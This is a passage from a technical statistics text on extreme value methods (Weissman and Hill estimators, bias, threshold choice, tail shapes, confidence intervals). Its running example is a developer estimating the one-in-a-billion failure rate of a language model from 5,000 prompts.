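The condition rules out keeping k at 100 while extrapolating to ever rarer events, because log d then grows and √k does not. It also rules out letting k grow only like (log n)² in the 1/n² example. The relative error would then not shrink to zero, even though the sample size and the number of exceedances both go to infinity. More generally, the extrapolation ratio d cannot grow as fast as e^(√k).

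A developer with a single sample cannot take a limit, but can calculate log d/√k, which is almost exactly the standard deviation of log p̂. In the running example it is 1.68. With the same k, it equals 1 when d is e^10, or about 22,000, which corresponds to an event of one in 1.1 million. Reducing it to 0.1 for a one-in-a-billion event, with the threshold still at the top 2%, would require about 28,000 exceedances and 1.4 million prompts.

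The theorem is safe to use in its relative-error form only when log d/√k is small. Textbooks often state the result for the relative error x̂_p/x_p − 1, and Beirlant and colleagues give the corresponding result for p̂/p − 1. These are close to the logarithmic errors when log d/√k is small, but not when it is 1.68. Treating p̂/p as normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.68 would give a 95% range from −2.3 to 4.3, although a probability estimate cannot be negative. On the log scale, the range is from 1/27 to 27. Daouia and colleagues also prefer the log scale for confidence intervals, saying that it tends to be more accurate in practice even though the two forms are equivalent in theory.

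### The average estimate can be infinite

Even when the Pareto model is exactly right, the Weissman quantile estimate is too high on average, and with few enough exceedances its mean is infinite. Write Y_i for the log-ratio of the ith exceedance to the threshold. The second factor in the estimator is then

d^γ̂ = exp((log d/k) · (Y_1 + Y_2 + … + Y_k))

which is a product of k independent factors. Each Y_i has an exponential distribution with mean γ, and for such a variable the mean of e^(sY) is 1/(1 − sγ) if sγ is below 1, and infinite otherwise. Setting s = log d/k and multiplying the k means together gives, for a given threshold u,

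mean of x̂_p = u · (1 − γ · log d/k)^(−k)

This is finite only while γ · log d is less than k. For the developer, γ · log d is 8.4 and k is 100, so the mean exists. It is about 65,000, or 45% above the true level of 44,721. The problem becomes much worse with fewer exceedances, as this table shows for the same 5,000 prompts and the same one-in-a-billion target, with u equal to the true quantile in each case:

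| k | γ · log d | Mean estimate divided by true level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.4 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 290 |
| 5 | 6.9 | infinite |

Every individual quantile estimate is finite, but their mean is infinite because the slope estimate is occasionally very high, and the resulting quantile estimates are large enough to make the mean diverge despite being rare. The median estimate is too low, by about 36% at k = 5 and about 3% at k = 100. The estimated tail probability has a finite mean because it cannot exceed k/n for any level above the threshold.

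With k = 100 and γ = 0.5, the mean of the estimated level becomes infinite only when log d reaches 200, far beyond any realistic target. But at the one-in-a-billion level the mean is already 45% too high, which matters to anyone who averages several estimates. Suppose two teams each find a threshold of 10, and their Hill estimates are 0.4 and 0.6. Their one-in-a-billion levels are about 8,300 and 240,000. The average of these is about 124,000, nearly three times the level for γ = 0.5.

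Daouia and colleagues therefore recommend combining Weissman estimates by taking their geometric mean, which averages their logarithms. In their simulations and real data, ordinary averages had substantially larger bias and variance. The geometric mean of the two teams' estimates is 44,721, the same level they would have obtained by averaging their slopes first.

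## Bias when the tail is not exactly Pareto, and the choice of k

The bands in the preceding section assume that the tail above the threshold is exactly Pareto. Most heavy tails only approach a power law, so they bend slightly on log-log axes. A line fitted to the top 100 scores reflects the curve's slope over those scores, which differs from the slope further out.

### The bias of the extrapolated level

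Let U(t) be the level that a new observation exceeds with probability 1/t. The threshold u estimates U(n/k), and the target is U(1/p), which is d times further along in t. In an exact Pareto tail, multiplying t by d multiplies the level by d^γ. The *second-order condition* adds the leading correction:

log U(td) − log U(t) ≈ γ · log d + A(t) · (1 − d^ρ)/|ρ|

The bias function A(t) measures how far the tail is from exact Pareto at t. It shrinks roughly in proportion to t^ρ, where ρ is negative, so the tail approaches Pareto form slowly when ρ is close to zero. Allouche, El Methni and Girard (2022) list values of ρ for standard distributions in *A refined Weissman estimator for extreme quantiles*. For Student's t with ν degrees of freedom, ρ is −2/ν, which is −2 for one degree of freedom and −0.2 for ten.

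The bend affects the Weissman estimate in two places. With t = n/k, the true log level lies A(n/k) · (1 − d^ρ)/|ρ| above the straight line that starts at the threshold with the true slope γ. If A is positive, the estimated level would therefore be too low even if γ were known.

The Hill estimate is also off. Each exceedance behaves like U((n/k) · Y), where Y exceeds y with probability 1/y. The mean of log Y is 1, which contributes γ to the average log-ratio. The mean of Y^ρ is 1/(1 − ρ), so the mean of (1 − Y^ρ)/|ρ| is also 1/(1 − ρ). The Hill estimate is therefore about γ + A(n/k)/(1 − ρ) on average. Extrapolation multiplies its error by log d, and subtracting the first error gives

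bias of log x̂_p ≈ A(n/k) · [log d/(1 − ρ) − (1 − d^ρ)/|ρ|]

The two terms have opposite signs and partly cancel close to the data. With ρ = −1/2, the bracket is −0.12 at d = 2, zero near d = 5.7 and only 0.17 at d = 10. For any negative ρ, it changes sign between d = 2.7 and d = 7.4. Further out, the second term levels off at 1/|ρ|, while the Hill term keeps growing with log d. At d = 2 × 10^7 the bracket is 11.2 − 2.0 = 9.2, so the second term offsets less than a fifth of the Hill bias.

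### A tail that straightens slowly

Suppose the developer's scores follow a Burr distribution with survival function

S(x) = 1/(1 + √x)²

so that U(t) = (√t − 1)². The true γ is 1, ρ is −1/2 and A(t) is about 1/√t. The local exponent, which is the downward slope of the curve on log-log axes, is √x/(1 + √x). It is 0.55 at the level that 20% of scores exceed, 0.86 at the level that 2% exceed, and 0.99 at a score of 10,000. The curve steepens on the way out, so a line fitted near the data is too shallow and makes extreme scores look too common.

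The true one-in-a-billion level is just under a billion. The table shows what the Weissman estimator typically returns from 5,000 scores, with the Hill estimate set to its expected value and the threshold set to the true quantile. The probability column gives the estimated probability of exceeding the true one-in-a-billion level. The last column gives the 95% band an analyst would calculate for that probability from the Pareto formula.

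| k | Typical Hill estimate | Level too high by a factor of | Probability too high by a factor of | Calculated 95% factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.04 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 630 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 21 |
| 300 | 1.20 | 21 | 12.5 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 1,900 | 180 | 2.4 |

Using more data in the fit thus narrows the band but makes the estimate worse. At k = 100, the estimate is nearly four times the true probability, but the band easily includes the true value. At k = 1,000, the bottom of the band is about 74 times the true probability. For ten billion queries, the developer would then forecast roughly 1,800 failures, give or take a factor of 2.4, instead of the correct 10.

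The bias formula leaves out terms in A² and higher powers, so it is inaccurate here when k is large. It predicts that the level will be 3.7 times too high at k = 100, close to the actual factor of 4.3, but 120 times too high at k = 1,000, where the actual factor is 1,900. At k = 1,000, A is 0.45, which is too large for those terms to be negligible.

### When the bias hides the risk

In the Burr example A is positive, so the error is on the cautious side. When A is negative, the Hill estimate of γ is too low, and for large d this makes extreme events look rarer than they are. Gösgens and colleagues note that if A(n/k) is negative and √k · |A(n/k)| is large, the Hill estimator almost always overestimates α = 1/γ. Raising k then makes it more certain that γ is underestimated.

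A mixture of two kinds of prompts can produce a negative A. Suppose that for 90% of prompts the chance of exceeding x falls like x^(−2), and for the other 10% like x^(−1):

S(x) = 0.9 · x^(−2) + 0.1 · x^(−1) for x ≥ 1

Far out in the tail, only the heavier part matters, so the true γ is 1. But with k = 100, nearly half the exceedances come from the lighter part, and the Hill estimate is typically 0.76. The estimated probability of exceeding the true one-in-a-billion level is then about 88 times too low, and the developer would forecast about 0.1 failures in ten billion queries instead of 10. With k = 1,000, the estimated probability is about 20,000 times too low.

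The developer could try to infer the sign of A from how the Hill estimate changes with k. The estimate rises with k in the Burr example (from 1.11 at k = 100 to 1.46 at k = 1,000) and falls in the mixture (from 0.76 to 0.60). This works when the bend lies within the range of the data, but a tail can also change beyond the largest observation.

### The best k for a distant target

The mean squared error of the Hill estimate is its variance, which falls like 1/k, plus its squared bias, which rises like k^(2|ρ|). The lecture notes *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* derive the threshold that minimises the sum. In the Burr example, this threshold leaves about 1.5 · √n exceedances, or 106 of the 5,000 scores.

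That k is best for estimating the slope, but the developer wants a tail probability. For that, Hall and Weissman used the mean squared error of the estimated probability at the target level as their criterion. Moriyama (2024), in *On tail inference in iid settings with nonnegative extreme value index*, restates the k that minimises this error. It is proportional to n^(2|ρ|/(1 + 2|ρ|)), with a constant that depends on the tail but not on the target, provided the logarithm of the target level grows in proportion to log n. For the Burr tail the formula again gives 106, because log d multiplies both the bias of the slope and its sampling error, leaving the balance between them unchanged.

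In a finite sample, the best k depends slightly on the target. If we combine the Burr tail's exact bias with the Pareto formula for the sampling variance, the best k for the log level is about 150 for an event of one in 500, 120 for one in 5,000 and 95 for one in a billion. It is larger for less extreme events because the partial cancellation reduces the bias from lowering the threshold.

Even the best k leaves a substantial bias. At that k, the squared bias is 1/(2|ρ|) times the variance, a ratio that also follows from a theorem of Danielsson and de Vries. The bias therefore equals the standard error when ρ = −1/2 and grows relative to it as ρ approaches zero. In the Burr example with k = 106, bias shifts the log level by about 1.5, and sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1.6.

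### Choosing k from the data

An analyst who doesn't know A and ρ can estimate them, calculate the bias and variance of the extrapolated level at each k, and choose the k with the smallest total error. *Bias-reduced extreme quantiles estimators of Weibull-tail distributions* (2011) does this for a family of lighter tails and credits Matthys and colleagues (2004) with a similar procedure for the Weissman estimator.

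Bootstrap methods instead resample the observations and measure how the estimates vary. The ordinary bootstrap, which draws n observations with replacement, fails here. As Danielsson and de Vries explain, the resampled Hill estimates average to the original Hill estimate, so the calculated bias is zero at every k. Choosing k this way would account for the lower variance at a larger k but not for the bias.

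Danielsson and de Vries avoid this problem with smaller resamples and a quantity whose true value they know:

1. On each resample, calculate the Hill estimate and a second estimate of γ, the mean squared log-ratio divided by twice the mean log-ratio. Both converge to γ, so their difference should be zero. The mean squared difference shrinks at the same rate as the error of the slope, and the k that minimises it is a constant multiple of the best k.
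2. Draw resamples of a size n₁ smaller than n, say 2,000 out of 5,000, and find the k₁ that minimises the average squared difference.
3. Repeat with a smaller size n₂ = n₁²/n, here 800, to find k₂. The best k grows like a power of the sample size, and the steps from 800 to 2,000 and from 2,000 to 5,000 are the same multiple, so k₁²/k₂ gives the corresponding value for the full sample.
4. Multiply by the constant that converts from the difference to the slope itself. This constant depends on ρ, which they estimate from k₁ and n₁.

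They then put the chosen k into the quantile or probability formula. The method minimises the error in the slope rather than in the extrapolated value, but this should make little difference when d is large, for the reason given above.

Their simulations used 250 samples of 5,000 observations from each distribution and replaced Hill's estimate with the second slope estimate. The chosen k was too large on average for every distribution with a known optimum. It averaged 1.7 times the optimum for Student's t with one degree of freedom, and 21.7 times for a stable distribution with α = 1.8. Stable distributions are a heavy-tailed family that includes the normal as its limit at α = 2. In the stable case, the estimated γ averaged 0.39 against a true value of 0.56, and the estimated one-in-15,000 level averaged 32.7 against a true level of 56.0.

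An event with probability one in 15,000 is just beyond the range of a sample of 5,000. At the developer's extrapolation ratio of 2 × 10^7, a slope of 0.39 instead of 0.56 would alone make the estimated tail probability about 1,100 times too low. An automatic choice of k can therefore work reasonably well near the edge of the sample but fail badly at one in a billion.

Hall and Weissman proposed a bootstrap for choosing k when estimating a tail probability. Ferreira, de Haan and Peng (2003) extended it to high quantiles in *On optimising the estimation of high quantiles of a probability distribution*. They use estimators that allow γ to be negative, and they also cover estimating the upper limit of a distribution that has one. This makes their method better suited to water levels than one that assumes a heavy tail.

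A simpler method is to choose the k that minimises the largest gap between the observed quantiles and those of the fitted Pareto tail. Danielsson, Ergun and de Vries (2024), in *Tail Index Estimation*, use this method and report that it does better in finite samples than methods based on large-sample theory or rules of thumb.

In the Burr example, such a comparison would probably rule out k = 1,000. The fitted line puts the one-in-500 level at about 1,250, while the true level is 456, and the tenth-largest of 5,000 scores will usually be much closer to 456. The fit at k = 100 puts that level (d = 10) at 470, too close to the true level to detect the error from the data, but its one-in-a-billion level (d = 2 × 10^7) is more than four times too high. Comparing the fit with the sample can therefore prevent the worst choices of k, but it can miss a bias that becomes large farther into the tail.

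### The refined Weissman estimator

All of these methods use one k for both the threshold and the slope. Allouche and colleagues use two. They keep k for the threshold and calculate the Hill estimate from a smaller number of observations, k′. The estimated level is

X(k+1) · d^γ̂(k′), with d = k/(np) as before

The smaller k′ reduces the Hill bias until it matches the opposite bias from the bend between the threshold and the target. The log level is then off by about

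A(n/k′) · log d/(1 − ρ) − A(n/k) · (1 − d^ρ)/|ρ|

If A(t) is proportional to t^ρ, then A(n/k′) equals A(n/k) · (k′/k)^|ρ|. Setting the total to zero and solving for k′ gives

k′ = k · [(1 − ρ)(1 − d^ρ)/(|ρ| · log d)]^(1/|ρ|)

A has dropped out, so the analyst needs to estimate only ρ. The share k′/k is below 1 once d exceeds the value at which the ordinary estimator's two biases cancel (about 5.7 for ρ = −1/2). It keeps falling as d grows, because log d magnifies the Hill bias while the other bias levels off.

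For a one-in-5,000 event in the Burr example, k = 1,000 gives k′ = 176. With the true ρ, the typical estimate is 14% below the true level, while the ordinary Weissman estimate with k = 1,000 is more than seven times too high. The 95% band extends by a factor of about 2.8 in each direction.

At one in a billion, the same k gives k′ = 24. The bias almost disappears, and the typical estimate is 22% too low instead of 1,900 times too high. But a slope estimated from 24 observations has a standard error of 20%, and the 95% band for the level extends a factor of about 2,100 each way. The ordinary estimator with k = 100 is typically 4.3 times too high, but its 95% band extends a factor of only 27 each way, so its total error on the log scale is considerably smaller. Starting from k = 100, the refined estimator's slope would be based on only three observations.

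Allouche and colleagues tested their refined estimator on quantiles closer to the data. They simulated 1,000 samples of 500 observations from each of 48 heavy-tailed distributions and estimated the levels exceeded with probability 1/500 and 1/1,000. They compared it with the ordinary Weissman estimator and six bias-corrected ones. In two of the 96 cases, every method had a mean squared relative error of at least 1. In the other 94, the refined estimator was the most accurate in 30 and the ordinary one in 8. The Corrected Weissman estimator of Gomes and Pestana, which corrects both the slope and the extrapolation factor, came second with 24.

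The following results are for the one-in-500 level of Burr distributions with γ = 1/4, measured by mean squared relative error:

| ρ | Ordinary Weissman | Refined Weissman | Corrected Weissman | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| −1 | 0.152 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| −1/2 | over 1 | 0.040 | 0.070 | 0.016 |
| −1/4 | over 1 | 0.090 | over 1 | 0.034 |

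The refined estimator is the best in only one of these four rows, but it never does badly. An error of 0.09 corresponds to a typical relative error of 30%. The refined estimator's advantage was clearest for the tails that approach the Pareto form most slowly, those with ρ = −1/8, where it was the best in 15 of the 19 comparisons.

Always estimating zero would give a mean squared relative error of exactly 1, so an estimator that scores above 1 in these comparisons does worse than that constant guess. This measure also penalises a level ten times too high far more than one ten times too low, although the low estimate is the dangerous one for the dike builder. An analyst worried about underestimating risk would learn more from errors on the log scale.

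The simulations do not include a case like the developer's. Allouche and colleagues left out Burr distributions with γ = 1 after every method failed in preliminary runs, even at one in 500.

They also applied the method to the 371 Belgian car insurance claims discussed earlier, estimating the level that one claim in 371 exceeds. With an estimated ρ of −0.76, they used 210 claims for the threshold and 69 for the slope, and obtained €8.3 million. The ordinary estimator, with k = 177 chosen by the same algorithm, gave €11.8 million. The largest claim was €7.9 million, which they take as support for the lower figure. This is weak evidence, since the largest of 371 claims falls below the true one-in-371 level about 37% of the time. A better reason to doubt the higher figure is that an earlier analysis of the same claims put the rarer one-in-1,000 level at €10.9 million.

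### Correcting the slope

Most work on bias has tried to improve the slope estimate itself. For a large class of tails that includes the Burr, A(t) equals γ · β · t^ρ for some constant β. The corrected Hill estimator estimates β and ρ, usually from many more observations than the slope, and removes the leading bias:

corrected γ̂ = γ̂ · [1 − β · (n/k)^ρ/(1 − ρ)]

In the Burr example β is 1. If the developer knew β and ρ, the correction would bring the slope at k = 1,000 down from 1.46 to 1.02. The estimate of the one-in-a-billion level would fall from 1,900 times too high to about half the true value. It would be too low because the correction removes the Hill bias but leaves a smaller, opposite bias from the bend beyond the threshold. The Corrected Weissman estimator adjusts for both biases, and with the true β and ρ its estimate would be about 15% too high.

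Henriques-Rodrigues, Caeiro and Gomes (2026) compare several newer corrections in *Nonlinear Reduced-Bias Extreme Value Index Estimators*. In large samples, these corrections remove the bias term proportional to A without increasing the variance, leaving a remainder proportional to A². Extrapolation multiplies this remainder by log d too. They note that no class of corrected estimators is best for every tail and threshold, and find that the gains from their nonlinear versions tend to shrink as ρ approaches zero.

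Estimating ρ is also hardest where the correction matters most. Danielsson and de Vries tested their estimator of ρ, which differs from the one in the 2026 comparison, on a tail with a logarithmic factor, for which the true ρ is zero. Their estimates averaged about −2.1. An analyst who relied on that figure would think the bias vanishes quickly above the threshold, when it hardly shrinks at all.

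## What the sample cannot rule out

A better choice of k or a bias correction still uses only the scores in the sample. The highest of the developer's 5,000 scores was probably around 100, while the failure level is 44,721. Comparing the one-in-a-billion forecast with what the developer could conclude without assuming a tail shape shows how much of the forecast comes from that assumption.

### The bound without a tail assumption

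If each prompt fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because log 0.05 is about −3. A developer who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 5,000 prompts the bound is 6 × 10^(−4), and a failure rate that high would produce about six million failures in ten billion queries.

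*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is exact for any number of failures, to samples from language models. When a sample of size n contains no failures, the two-sided 95% interval runs from zero to about 3.7/n. The lower limit stays at zero no matter how many more prompts the developer tests without a failure.

The forecast of 10^(−9) is 600,000 times lower than the 3/n bound, and the whole difference comes from the assumed shape of the tail. Without that assumption, we can conclude from the scores only that answers exceed the failure level no more often than they exceed the highest score in the sample. Lowering the bound to 10^(−9) would take three billion prompts without a failure.

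*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves a related limit. For any fixed scoring rule and any maximum number of independent trials, there is a failure rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however diverse the prompts. A stricter rule that also flags borderline answers can raise the measured rate above that level. But the developer would then be measuring the rate of borderline answers, and would still have to extrapolate from it to the rate of real failures.

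### A tail that changes beyond the sample

The general reason for the gap is that regions without data provide no information, so any statistical guarantee about them needs further assumptions (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026, *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*). The usual assumption for heavy tails is regular variation, but Gösgens and colleagues show that even this isn't enough for a guarantee that holds at a given sample size.

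We can take any distribution, leave it unchanged up to the level that one observation in t₀ exceeds, and replace the tail beyond that level with an exact Pareto tail of any α. The new distribution is regularly varying with that α, whatever the original looked like. With probability at least 1 − n/t₀, a sample of n observations contains nothing beyond that level.

Suppose the developer's scores follow a Pareto tail with α = 2 up to 1,414, the one-in-a-million level, and α = 1/2 above it. At least 99.5% of samples of 5,000 would contain no score from the heavier part. The Hill estimate would look the same at every k, and so would any diagnostic plot. But the true probability of exceeding 44,721 would be about 1.8 × 10^(−7), and ten billion queries would produce about 1,800 failures instead of 10. (A rare kind of prompt that the sample happens to lack could have this effect.)

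If the tail changes closer to the data, the possible error is larger, but the sample is more likely to include scores beyond the change. If it changes at the level that one score in 1,667 exceeds, 5% of samples of 5,000 will contain no scores above that level. With a heavy enough tail beyond it, the failure probability can be almost 1 in 1,667, or 6 × 10^(−4), which is the 3/n bound for n = 5,000.

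An estimator can protect against every such switch only if its estimate of α approaches zero as n grows, whatever the original distribution. Suppose that, for large n, an estimator rarely overestimates α for any regularly varying distribution. As t₀ grows with n fixed, samples from the switched distribution become indistinguishable from samples of the original. The estimator must therefore usually return a value below the new α even on data from the original distribution, and the new α can be as small as we like.

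The extrapolation is useless if α is zero, because the factor (x/u)^(−α) becomes 1 and the estimated probability of exceeding any level, however high, is k/n. The developer would forecast that 2% of queries fail, or 200 million in ten billion.

Gösgens and colleagues therefore ask for a *pointwise* guarantee. For each regularly varying distribution taken separately, the probability of overestimating α must fall at a stated exponential rate as the sample grows. Rescaled versions of the Hill estimator, covered in the next section, can meet this condition. However, the sample size at which the guarantee becomes useful depends on the unknown distribution. With the switch at one in a million and k = 100, the threshold doesn't pass the switch until the sample has more than 100 million prompts. A developer with 5,000 prompts cannot check whether that sample is large enough for the guarantee to be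 useful.

The pointwise guarantee is still useful because it excludes estimators that would keep overestimating α however large the sample, and it allows the rest to be compared. If the tail is already close to Pareto at the threshold, the guarantee also describes how quickly extra exceedances reduce the risk of a large overestimate.

An analyst can limit how far the tail may depart from a power law, which is a middle course between allowing every regularly varying tail and assuming an exact Pareto one. *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile* (2022) constructs intervals that are valid for every tail within such a limit, and proves that such intervals cannot be shorter than a constant multiple of the largest departure allowed. The analyst has to choose the limit, and the sample cannot confirm it for the part of the tail beyond the data. *Lower bounds to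 the accuracy of inference on heavy tails* (2014) proves lower bounds on the error of any estimator of α over a broad class of heavy tails, so a better estimator would not remove the problem either.

### Two tails with the same slope at the threshold

A tail doesn't need a sudden switch to mislead the developer. In a *Weibull-type tail*, high quantiles grow like a power of log(1/p) instead of a power of 1/p:

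x_p = c · (log(1/p))^w

The exponential distribution has w = 1, and the normal distribution behaves like w = 1/2. On log-log axes, the local slope of the quantiles is w/log(1/p), which shrinks steadily further out. At the developer's threshold p is 0.02 and log(1/p) is 3.91, so a tail with w = 1.96 has a local slope of exactly 0.5 there. Here are its levels beside those of the Pareto tail with γ = 0.5, with the threshold at 10 in both cases:

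| Tail probability p | Pareto level | Weibull-type level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 500 | 32 | 25 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 100 | 46 |
| 1 in a million | 1,414 | 118 |
| 1 in a billion | 44,721 | 261 |

Suppose failures begin at a score of 261, which is 26 times the threshold. The probability that a query fails is then 10^(−9) under the Weibull-type tail and about 3 × 10^(−5) under the Pareto tail. In ten billion queries, the expected number of failures is 10 under the first and about 290,000 under the second.

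The comparison slightly overstates the Hill estimator's error, because the estimator averages over all the scores above the threshold and so picks up some of the bend. On scores from this Weibull-type tail it would typically return 0.41, not 0.5. A Pareto line with that slope still gives a probability of about 7 × 10^(−6) at 261, which is about 7,000 times too high.

The developer would see little in the data to suggest that the tail is not Pareto. The fitted Pareto line gives a one-in-500 level of 26, close to the true level of 25. The 100 scores above the threshold would typically be only about four times as likely under the Weibull-type tail that produced them as under a Pareto tail with slope 0.41.

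An analyst who believes the tail is Weibull-type can use a different formula, which Diebolt, Gardes and colleagues (2011), in *Bias-Reduced Extreme Quantile Estimators of Weibull Tail-Distributions*, credit to Beirlant and co-authors (1996):

estimated x_p = X(k) · (log(1/p)/log(n/k))^w

*Bias-reduced estimators of the Weibull tail-coefficient* (2011) calls this a "Weissman-type estimator". It also starts from a high observation and multiplies by a power of a ratio, but the ratio is one of logarithms. For the developer it is 5.3, compared with 20 million for d. Diebolt and colleagues estimate w by

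estimated w = (1/k) · Σ i · log(n/i) · [log X(i) − log X(i+1)], summed over i = 1 to k

Without the factor log(n/i), this would be the Hill estimator written in terms of the gaps between neighbouring observations. The factor comes from the local slope, which is w/log(1/p), where p is about i/n at the ith largest observation.

With 100 typical scores from the example, this formula gives a one-in-a-billion level of about 261, with a 95% band from roughly 140 to 500. The Weissman estimator gives about 10,000 for the same scores, with a band from 2,600 to 39,000. The bands don't overlap because each covers only the sampling error under its own assumption.

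The choice between the two tails matters less nearer the data. Diebolt and colleagues analysed 154 flood peaks above 65 cubic metres per second on the River Nidd in Yorkshire, recorded over 35 years. They estimated w at 0.91, the 50-year flood at 321.5 cubic metres per second and the 100-year flood at 359. Extending the same tail gives a 10,000-year flood of about 600. A Pareto line through the 50-year and 100-year levels gives about 750, and puts the return period of a flood of 600 at around 2,500 years. An error of a factor of four could matter a great deal to a dam builder, but it is much smaller than an error of a factor of thousands.

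One response is to assume a family wide enough to contain both kinds of tail. *Approximation of high quantiles from intermediate quantiles* (De Valk, 2013) replaces regular variation with a condition on how the logarithm of the quantile grows with log(1/p). Pareto and Weibull-type tails both satisfy this condition, as does the lognormal distribution, whose tail lies between them.

De Valk simulated samples of 32 to 65,536 observations and estimated the level exceeded with probability 1/n², which is about one in four billion for the largest samples. He compared his estimator with a standard one based on the generalized Pareto distribution. For each, he used the number of top observations that minimised its error, which an analyst could not do without knowing the true level. On lognormal data, the standard estimates were still well above the true level and larger samples did not bring them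 closer, while the bias of his estimator quickly vanished. On two heavy-tailed distributions, both methods performed reasonably well, though his estimates generally varied more in small samples.

The guarantee for the wider family is weaker. Under de Valk's basic condition, the ratio of the *logarithms* of the estimated and true probabilities tends to 1, but the ratio of the probabilities themselves may not tend to 1. If the true probability is one in a billion, a 10% error in the logarithm changes the estimate by a factor of about 8.

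### Tails with a ceiling

Some quantities follow a power law only up to a maximum. Deaths from an earthquake cannot exceed the number of people alive, and an insurance policy may limit the payout. Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Gomes (2015), in *Tail fitting for truncated and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions*, study such *truncated* tails. They distinguish rough truncation, where the maximum is close enough to the threshold that the data visibly depart from a power law, from light truncation, where the maximum is so far above the threshold that it hardly affects the sample.

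Their estimator needs one more quantity, q, which is the odds that a value from the uncut Pareto distribution would exceed the ceiling. Leaving aside small-sample adjustments, the estimated level is

estimated x_p = u · [(q + k/n)/(q + p)]^(1/α)

If q is zero, this is the Weissman estimator. If q is positive, the level stops rising once p is much smaller than q, and setting p to zero gives an estimate of the ceiling. The estimate of α must also allow for the truncation, because the missing large values make the Hill estimate of γ too low.

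Beirlant and colleagues applied this to the 124 earthquakes between 1900 and 2011 that killed at least 1,000 people. On log-log axes, the death tolls follow a straight line for much of their range and then bend downwards. For the 21 deadliest earthquakes, the Hill estimator gives an α of 0.90 and the truncated model gives 0.43. A ceiling of around 400,000 deaths fits the data well. The Pareto line with α = 0.90 implies an infinite average death toll, and that about one such earthquake in a million would kill more than eight billion people.

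Aban, Meerschaert and Panorska (2006) test for truncation by calculating how many observations the fitted Pareto line predicts above the highest one in the sample, which is k · (u/X(1))^α. In the developer's case, a highest score of 100 gives a prediction of 1, which is unremarkable. A highest score of 50 would give a prediction of 4, and the chance of then seeing none is e^(−4), or about 2%. Tests of this kind found evidence of a maximum size among 2,296 wildfires in Alberta, but could not reject an ordinary Pareto tail for 2,627 wildfires in Portugal. Fires in Portugal may still have a maximum size that the data did not come close enough to reveal.

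The developer could not detect a ceiling at 1,000. An uncut Pareto tail exceeds that score with probability 2 in a million, so even without the ceiling only about 1% of samples would contain a score above it. With the ceiling, the Pareto line would still be about five times too high at a score of 900, and it would give a probability of 10^(−9) for a failure level that no answer can reach. The corrected formula doesn't help, because at p = 10^(−9) its estimate depends almost entirely on q, and a q of 2 in a million cannot be distinguished from zero with 5,000 prompts. Beirlant and colleagues advise against using their estimator far beyond the data when truncation is light.

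The developer should also check whether the ceiling applies to the harm or only to the score. If the harm itself has a maximum, the Pareto line overstates the risk. If the scoring program cannot return a number above 1,000, the line overstates how often high scores occur, but answers could still be as harmful as before. Failures defined by a score above 1,000 would go unrecorded.

### Why extrapolate at all

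Statisticians who use these methods accept much of this criticism. Coles (2001), in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, grants that extrapolation takes a "leap of faith" and that there is no simple defence against the objection. He replies that engineers have to build the sea wall to some height, so they will extrapolate one way or another, and a method with some mathematical rationale is better than one with none. The old Dutch rule of adding half a metre to the highest recorded water level, for example, was also an extrapolation.

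Regular variation is also a weaker assumption than the alternatives, since it restricts only the limiting behaviour of the tail. If an analyst instead fits a lognormal distribution to all 5,000 scores, thousands of ordinary answers determine the estimate of the one-in-a-billion level. Engelke and colleagues compare the generalized Pareto approximation to the central limit theorem because both hold under mild conditions for many distributions.

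But regular variation is a mild assumption because it excludes so little. Every switched distribution in the construction by Gösgens and colleagues is regularly varying, including the one with 1,800 failures. Regular variation only describes a limit, and de Valk notes that a limit alone is of little use for quantiles beyond the sample. To extrapolate from 5,000 prompts to the one-in-a-billion level, the developer has to assume that the tail is already nearly Pareto at the threshold and stays that way while the probability falls by a factor of 20 million. This assumption is much stronger than regular variation, so the defence of regular variation does not justify it.

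The argument from necessity is more persuasive when the extrapolation is short. Coles's example is a sea wall that must last 100 years, designed from 10 years of data, so the target is about ten times rarer than anything the record would be expected to contain. For the developer, that factor is 200,000. Coles also notes that a model that fits the observed extremes badly is unlikely to extrapolate well, but the Weibull-type example shows that a good fit isn't enough. Evidence for a Pareto tail over that distance would have to come from outside the 5,000 scores, for example from much larger samples of similar models' answers in which the rare failures occur.

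## Confidence intervals and cautious bounds, and how they perform

Even if the scores have a Pareto tail, or nearly one, the estimate of one in a billion comes from just 100 scores. The developer therefore needs either a confidence interval around it or a cautious bound to use instead, one that is unlikely to understate the risk. Intervals are usually judged by their *coverage*, the proportion of samples in which they contain the true value. Many intervals for extreme quantiles have coverage below their nominal 90% or 95%.

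### Three intervals for a high quantile

Peng and Qi propose three confidence intervals for the level that a new observation exceeds with probability p. (They use the symbol γ for the tail index, which is α here.) The simplest treats the logarithm of the Weissman estimate as normal, with standard deviation γ · log d/√k:

x̂_p · exp(± z · γ̂ · log d/√k)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. In the running example, the interval for the one-in-a-billion level runs from about 8,600 to 232,000, a factor of 5.2 below and above the estimate of 44,721.

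Their likelihood ratio method tests one candidate level x at a time. Among all Pareto tails that give x a probability of exactly p, it finds the one that fits the data best, and compares its likelihood with that of the unrestricted fit. The 95% interval contains every x for which the log-likelihood falls by no more than 1.92, half the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. If we ignore a small adjustment to the share above the threshold, twice the fall is

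2k · (r − 1 − log r), where r = log(x̂_p/u)/log(x/u)

Here r is the α that the candidate level requires, divided by the Hill estimate of α. In the example, the interval runs from about 10,400 to 296,000. Its lower end is the point estimate divided by 4.3, and its upper end is the point estimate multiplied by 6.6. The interval extends further upwards because 100 log-ratios with a given average fit a slope 20% above that average better than one 20% below it.

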